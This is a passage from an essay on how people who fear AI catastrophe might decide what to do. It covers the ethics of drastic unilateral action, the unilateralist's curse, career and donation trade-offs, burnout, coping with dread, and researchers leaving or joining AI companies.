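Yudkowsky says he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he is confident that no such act exists. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone with more faith in their own plan could use the same rule to justify almost anything. His argument about trust is stronger, because lies make it harder for people to work together whether or not survival is likely.

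### The case for breaking the rules

One commenter thought this was too cautious. They argued that dignity exists only in human minds, so it won't matter if humanity dies out, and that people should break moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 gain. They proposed delaying AI by shutting down the supply of computer chips and shunning people who make AI more capable. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, and whether the world would survive even with another three or six years. The commenter admitted that the odds were low and that they weren't good at judging probabilities below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that they were proposing to do something bad when everyone would almost certainly die anyway, and that it would damage the reputations of people who were watching for a real opportunity.

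Buying time isn't unethical in itself, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt by international agreement. The ethics of pursuing a halt depend on whether people use persuasion and law or threats and sabotage.

The small size of the proposed gain isn't a good reason to dismiss the commenter, either. One in 100,000 is ten microdooms, as much as some estimates give for a whole career in AI safety. But nobody can measure a gain that small, and a minor side effect could cancel it. If 2,000 researchers would each avert ten microdooms, a scandal that made their work 0.05% less effective would cancel the plan's benefit. One reply to the commenter noted that people often misjudge even whether such plans help or hurt.

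Another reader suspected that people often cite hidden side effects as an excuse, and that those who feel uncomfortable about breaking a rule look for bad consequences only until they find some. The suspicion is reasonable, and people should look for good side effects as carefully as bad ones. But bad ones are easier to produce, because solving alignment may require many things to go right, whereas one person can wreck a negotiation or kill somebody.

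A commenter on Ladish's post used this asymmetry to argue that a slogan could inspire many useful projects and still do harm overall if it persuaded a few people to try something drastic. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This example is only partly reassuring, because the cult fell far short of its aims but still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

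### The unilateralist's curse

Even thoughtful people with good motives can do harm if enough of them are able to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who are working on a vaccine and accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, because somebody could make a weapon from it. The most optimistic scientist thinks publishing would help people develop defences and mentions the discovery at a conference, so that one person's judgement decides the outcome for the whole group.

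In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action whose true value is V. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%, even though none of them is selfish or biased towards acting.

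People can partly correct for this without talking to each other if each of them, before acting, considers what the action is probably worth given that everyone else who could have taken it has decided not to. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a group of four does best if each person acts only when they estimate the action's value to be above 1. The table shows the effect of that threshold for groups of different sizes.

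| People able to act | Someone takes a harmful action (value −1), threshold 0 | Someone takes a harmful action (value −1), threshold 1 | Someone takes a helpful action (value +1), threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 94% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | Over 99.9% |

In a group of four, the extra caution prevents most of the mistakes and rarely stops a good action. A group of twenty needs an even higher threshold.

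The curse also applies when any one person can block something. If each of twenty officials could wreck an AI treaty by leaking a draft, the official who thought worst of the treaty would decide whether it survived.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations would act alone less often. They could share their evidence, raise their threshold for acting or defer to others. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that punishment, loyalty and the fear of standing out already discourage dissent, so another rule against it could slow progress. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that universal conformity would have made history go better. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery.

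Schindler and Tubman both broke the law and deceived people, so their examples challenge the view that doing so is always wrong. But they could see whom they were rescuing and from what. A person who sabotages a laboratory to lower the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point will never find out whether the sabotage worked. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

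Deferring to a group makes most sense when its members have thought independently. If they all got their opinion from the same teacher, their agreement is worth little more than the teacher's opinion. This is a concern in AI safety, where many people learned about the problem from the same few writers. One commenter recommended that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own views but consulting others before they do anything important.

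### Testing a proposed plan

Anyone considering a drastic plan should first list everything that has to be true for it to work, and estimate the chance that all of it is true. They should then ask how much harm the plan would do if one of those assumptions were false, including harm to other people's efforts, and whether anyone could undo that harm. They should normally drop any plan that depends on deceiving people.

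Suppose an employee at an AI company thinks a new model is dangerous and considers exaggerating a test result to stop its release. The managers would have to believe the result, cancel the release, and never discover the truth. If each of these has a 50% chance, and they are independent, the plan works one time in eight. If the managers repeat the test and find the exaggeration, they may release the model anyway and ignore the employee's next warning, even if it is accurate.

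The employee could instead report the real result and explain why it is worrying. This might fail too, but it wouldn't make the next warning less believable. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults its staff had found and reported.

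## Deciding how much of a life to give

Most people who take the danger from AI seriously haven't made AI their career, and they have at least five options. The best one depends on what they believe about the problem and what they are good at.

| Option | What a person must believe for it to be best | What they must be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | The work lowers the risk, and the employer wouldn't easily find anyone as good | The job itself, for several years |
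| Part-time help | An organisation needs a skill too rarely to hire for it | Something useful in small amounts, such as contract law, statistics or computer security |
| Donating | Good projects are short of money more than of people | Earning well, and judging projects or finding someone who can |
| Public advocacy | Companies won't slow down unless voters and governments make them | Explaining the danger accurately to people who don't already accept it |
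| Something else | Their work on AI would achieve little or do harm, or another problem needs them more | Whatever they would do instead |

Suppose a lawyer earns $400,000 a year and gives away a tenth. If a safety researcher costs $150,000 a year, the donation pays for about 27% of one. The lawyer could retrain as a researcher but, like Ana in the earlier example, might add only 37% of their output, because somebody nearly as good would otherwise have taken the job. Switching would do more for safety only if the lawyer became more than about 72% as productive as the researcher the donation would have helped hire (0.267 / 0.37). This assumes that the money brings in someone who wouldn't otherwise work in the field, and it ignores the years of retraining.

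A part-time volunteer who gives five hours a week but needs two hours of a busy researcher's time may add very little. Part-time help suits people who already know how to do the task.

### Whether a large benefit creates an obligation

Imagine a novelist who could become a good safety researcher but would rather write novels. She trusts an estimate that her research would avert ten microdooms, a one-in-100,000 reduction in the risk. After the earlier allowances for survivors and age, that is worth about 20,000 lives among people now alive.

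The philosopher Peter Singer gives the most demanding answer. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. His general principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer was writing about famine relief, where the benefit is fairly certain. If the principle also covers expected lives, the novelist should change careers, because her books are hardly comparable to 20,000 deaths. The principle would still allow her to rest and see her friends, mainly because exhausted people do worse research.

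But Singer's principle applies to other causes as well as AI. With Hazem's sceptical inputs, the same career is worth about 40 lives, and bed nets could save as many for $200,000, or $5,000 a year for 40 years. If she believed those inputs, she could keep writing and do as much good as the researcher by donating that money.

Bernard Williams objected to running a person's life by such calculations. In 1973 he described George, a chemist with a family to support, who can't find a job. A colleague offers to get him one in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and speed up the research. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer treats George's deepest commitments as one more preference to weigh, and so cuts him off from the convictions that make his actions his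 own.

The novelist is in a similar position. Her one-in-100,000 effect depends on what AI companies and a few thousand other researchers do, so whether she may keep writing depends on how careful or reckless they are. Williams didn't think personal commitments always outweigh other considerations, so even if his objection is correct, it might still be right that she should change careers. His objection also doesn't help someone who wants to quit but whose deepest commitment is to preventing extinction.

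Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposes a compromise in which people may give their own interests extra weight. In a simple version, they may refuse a sacrifice unless the good it would do others is more than M times their own loss. Scheffler didn't set a value for M. Suppose the novelist would lose half the value of the rest of her life by changing careers, which we can count as half a life. She may refuse if M is at least 40,000 (20,000 / 0.5), or at least 80 with Hazem's inputs.

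Ordinary morality already allows large multipliers, even though those sound absurd. Someone who spends $5,000 on a holiday could have saved a child's life with the money. If the holiday is worth a thousandth of a life to them, they need an M of 1,000 to justify it. Singer would conclude that ordinary morality is badly wrong. Alternatively, the permission may limit how much a person must give up over a lifetime, whatever the stakes. The novelist might then owe a tenth of her income, or a few years, but not her whole career.

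Uncertainty about the estimate also weakens any duty. If her effect could be a thousandth of what she thinks, or harmful, it is hard to say she would wrong anyone by writing novels instead. She still has a strong reason to find out more, and to give something in the meantime.

### How hard to work

In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that when the odds seemed about even, he had worked so hard that he was borrowing against his own future, and that he had to some extent burned himself out. He didn't regret this, because he wouldn't have wanted the world to end without anyone having tried. But by the time of the post, he was taking time partly off and trying a little less hard.

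*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* similarly advises people to work more and play less when there is a clear path to success, and to sacrifice less of the present when there isn't. It credits Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with the idea of a trade between versions of yourself in different worlds, in which the version whose effort matters works harder and the version with little influence gets more time for hobbies. This fits the success curve, on which extra progress is worth most when the odds of success are about even.

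Near-even odds justify burning out only if the extra work done beforehand is worth more than the work lost afterwards. Suppose someone working at a moderate pace produces one unit of useful work a year, while someone working at an intense pace produces 1.5 but leaves the field after two years. At some point human safety work stops mattering, because AI takes over the research or the outcome is settled.

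| Human safety work stops mattering after | Two intense years, then exit | Moderate pace for up to ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 years | 3 | 2 |
| 3 years | 3 | 3 |
| 5 years | 3 | 5 |
| 10 years | 3 | 10 |

The intense plan is better only if the work stops mattering within three years. The moderate plan compares even better if people become more productive with experience. If they improve by 20% each year, ten moderate years produce about 26 units of work and two intense years produce 3.3, and the moderate plan catches up after about 2.8 years.

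Nobody knows the date, so it may be more realistic to assume a fixed chance each year that the work stops mattering. If experience brings no gain, the intense plan is better only if that chance is above about 42% a year. At 42%, the chance that the work still matters after two years is about one in three.

A few informed people expect something that fast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recently shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). That is close to the break-even point. But human work may still matter after AGI arrives. If Karnofsky is right that a few months with human-level AI could decide a great deal, those could be the most valuable months of a researcher's career, and someone who collapsed just before then would miss them.

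An intense pace may also produce less than 50% more output. The economist John Pencavel studied British munitions workers in the First World War and found that output rose in proportion to hours only up to about 49 hours a week. At 70 hours, workers produced little more than at 56. Making shells is very different from research, but tired people seem unlikely to do better at work that requires judgement.

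Burnout doesn't have to end a career. Someone who repeatedly works at one and a half times the normal pace for two years and then takes a year off produces as much as someone who works steadily. But they can't know beforehand how long recovery will take. Taking breaks early is safer, though people who follow AI closely find it hard. In November, thezvi took a real vacation, came back to a huge backlog of news and wondered whether he would ever dare take another.

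### Living with the belief

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares the expectation of catastrophe to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everybody has it. The writer guessed that the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%. The writer had become a parent about a year before the post and wasn't sure the child would live to be a teenager. The writer's wife had recently written in a letter to their daughter that she didn't know whether they could offer her a good world, or one that would last long, but that they could give her a good childhood and "a house filled with love".

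The guide recommends accepting painful feelings without accepting the situation, rather than seeking relief, as people commonly do, by believing something more pleasant or avoiding the subject. Grief can then exist alongside a good meal or an afternoon with a child, and it often recedes when people don't fight it. The guide also divides life into harvesting value now and sowing for later. People need some enjoyment to stay productive, and what they enjoy will have been worth having even if the worst happens.

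The writer noticed a temptation to round the odds of survival down to zero, because uncertainty is harder to bear and bad news hurts more while there is hope. Someone who gives in to this may stop doing useful work for the sake of their own comfort.

Some readers had a harder time than the guide allows for. One had panic attacks for months after an illness and a run of AI news made death feel real. Another thought that constantly facing the worst sounded like an obsessive disorder, in which people go over the same fear hoping for an insight that will relieve it. That reader cares about work, family and doom, and deliberately avoids choosing the most important one and doing only that. The guide suggests therapy for people who can't think about anything but doom.

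Soares is less interested in living with grief. In "Detach the Grim-o-Meter", he advised people not to let their mood track the state of the world. A person can believe that things are getting worse and still be cheerful. The world contains so much suffering that a mood that tracked it accurately would always be grim, and feeling worse doesn't make anyone more effective.

David Udell's *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* (EU stands for expected utility) is closer to Soares. Udell argues that gloom is useful only when it is about something a person can change, and that worrying about the part of the risk nobody can change is like worrying about money already spent. So someone whose estimate has just got much worse should feel the distress, then go back to doing whatever has the highest expected value. He adds that trying hard is still worth about as much as saving a whole planet's civilisation.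 That assumes humanity would have a long future, which a high risk in every later century would make unlikely. Most people also can't stop feeling something just because it isn't useful, so the guide's advice is probably easier for them to follow.

Anyone thinking about having children has to make a harder choice with the same uncertain risk estimates. At a 10% risk, the usual considerations should dominate. At 95%, a couple has to ask whether a short life would be good for the child and whether they could bear the fear. A happy childhood has value even if nothing follows it. Children take time away from safety work, but family can also make the work possible. Thezvi wrote that he wasn't sure he could do his work without his wife and family.

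### What climate research suggests

Psychologists know much more about people who fear climate change than about people who fear AI. In 2021, Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Over half agreed that "humanity is doomed", and 39% were hesitant to have children. Evidently people can believe in doom and still get on with life, although the belief harms many young people.

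The largest experiment on whether fear leads to action is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Vlasceanu and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. Frightening information worked best for getting people to share a message about climate change, raising sharing by 12.1%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, but by only 2.6%. The researchers also measured effort with a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

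How much people do may also depend on where their hope comes from. In 2012, Maria Ojala published a survey of 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. Those whose hope came from trust in their own and other people's actions did more for the environment, while those whose hope came from playing down the problem did less. The survey can't show which came first, because acting may itself make people hopeful.

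Experiments on other subjects, mostly health, suggest that frightening messages work better when they also say that action will help. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't.

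The evidence on distress about AI is much poorer. In 2024, Alkhalifah and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia and reported that 96% had some fear of death connected with AI. A figure that high probably reflects how the researchers asked the question more than how many people are seriously distressed.

The climate findings apply only partly to AI risk. They suggest that fear alone gets people talking but does little to get them working, which is a reason to give frightened people something specific to do. But the studies measured small acts by ordinary people rather than decisions about careers that last decades. Climate action also includes many familiar things anybody can do, and every tenth of a degree of warming avoided helps. Someone who fears AI has far fewer options and may think the outcome is all or nothing. Smaller, reachable goals could give that person a sense of being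 effective, which is part of what Yudkowsky's measure of dignity was meant to provide, though the person could feel effective while achieving nothing.

### Leaving an AI company, or staying

The choice is harder for employees of AI companies, because their work may be adding to the risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and announced it on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

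Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the company's power. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what growing pressure would do. His warning is therefore an argument about incentives, which anyone can check without trusting his account of what happened inside the company.

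Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing with him and promising a bill to pause AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk after the post, but note that AI company chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. Nobody can say how much of the surge Coxon caused. Few people who resign can expect an audience as large as his, so anyone who leaves in order to speak should ask whether leaving would still be worthwhile if only a few hundred people listened.

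Two colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising AI systems more capable than people, said many staff desperately want to slow down. He does safety research at the company because he hopes it will make extinction less likely, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

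Coxon, Hubinger and Marks could all be right about their own jobs. A company that loses a pretraining researcher slows down a little until it finds a replacement, but one that loses a good safety researcher may lose work that nobody else would do. Hubinger and Marks also showed that staff could say alarming things in public without resigning first, at least at Anthropic that month. But Coxon said that senior people soften their language in public, and employees with valuable shares have a financial reason to do so.

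Some people leave a company and keep working on the same problem elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he wrote *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), and was about to join METR. He thinks governments won't restrain AI development while only the companies can see how fast it is going, so he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He had planned to explain why he left at some point, and Coxon's resignation made him do it sooner.

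Alex Turner, who had argued against dignity as a goal, rallied more than 250 Google employees behind a petition over a Pentagon contract and sent Google DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. He resigned after Google signed the deal, because he thought it lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that he urged AI companies to learn from safety work in other industries.

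Others have done the opposite. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, he had written reports on AI systems that seek power or scheme against their makers. Karnofsky has joined Anthropic too. He thinks an AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others copy and trying out policies that regulators could later require.

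The usual argument for staying is that somebody worse would take the job, as Williams's George was told. Benton says many safety researchers feel caught between stopping, which lets less conscientious people replace them, and continuing, which risks taking part in enormous harm. The argument for staying is sometimes true, but it can justify almost anything. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned a few months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He believes the company's leaders sincerely care about the world, and that this is part of the problem. If they think Anthropic will do more good than its rivals, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and each compromise becomes easier to defend. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating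 it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

People who have left also have a motive to think they were right to go, and Zarkesh says his reservations hardened after he resigned. An employee can guard against both biases by listing, before joining or soon after, what would make them leave, and giving the list to a friend outside the company. The list might include the company releasing a model that failed its own safety tests, or forbidding staff to publish bad results. Somebody who resigns with a public accusation probably can't go back, so an employee has good reason to wait for one of the listed events, as long as they don't rewrite the list each time one happens.
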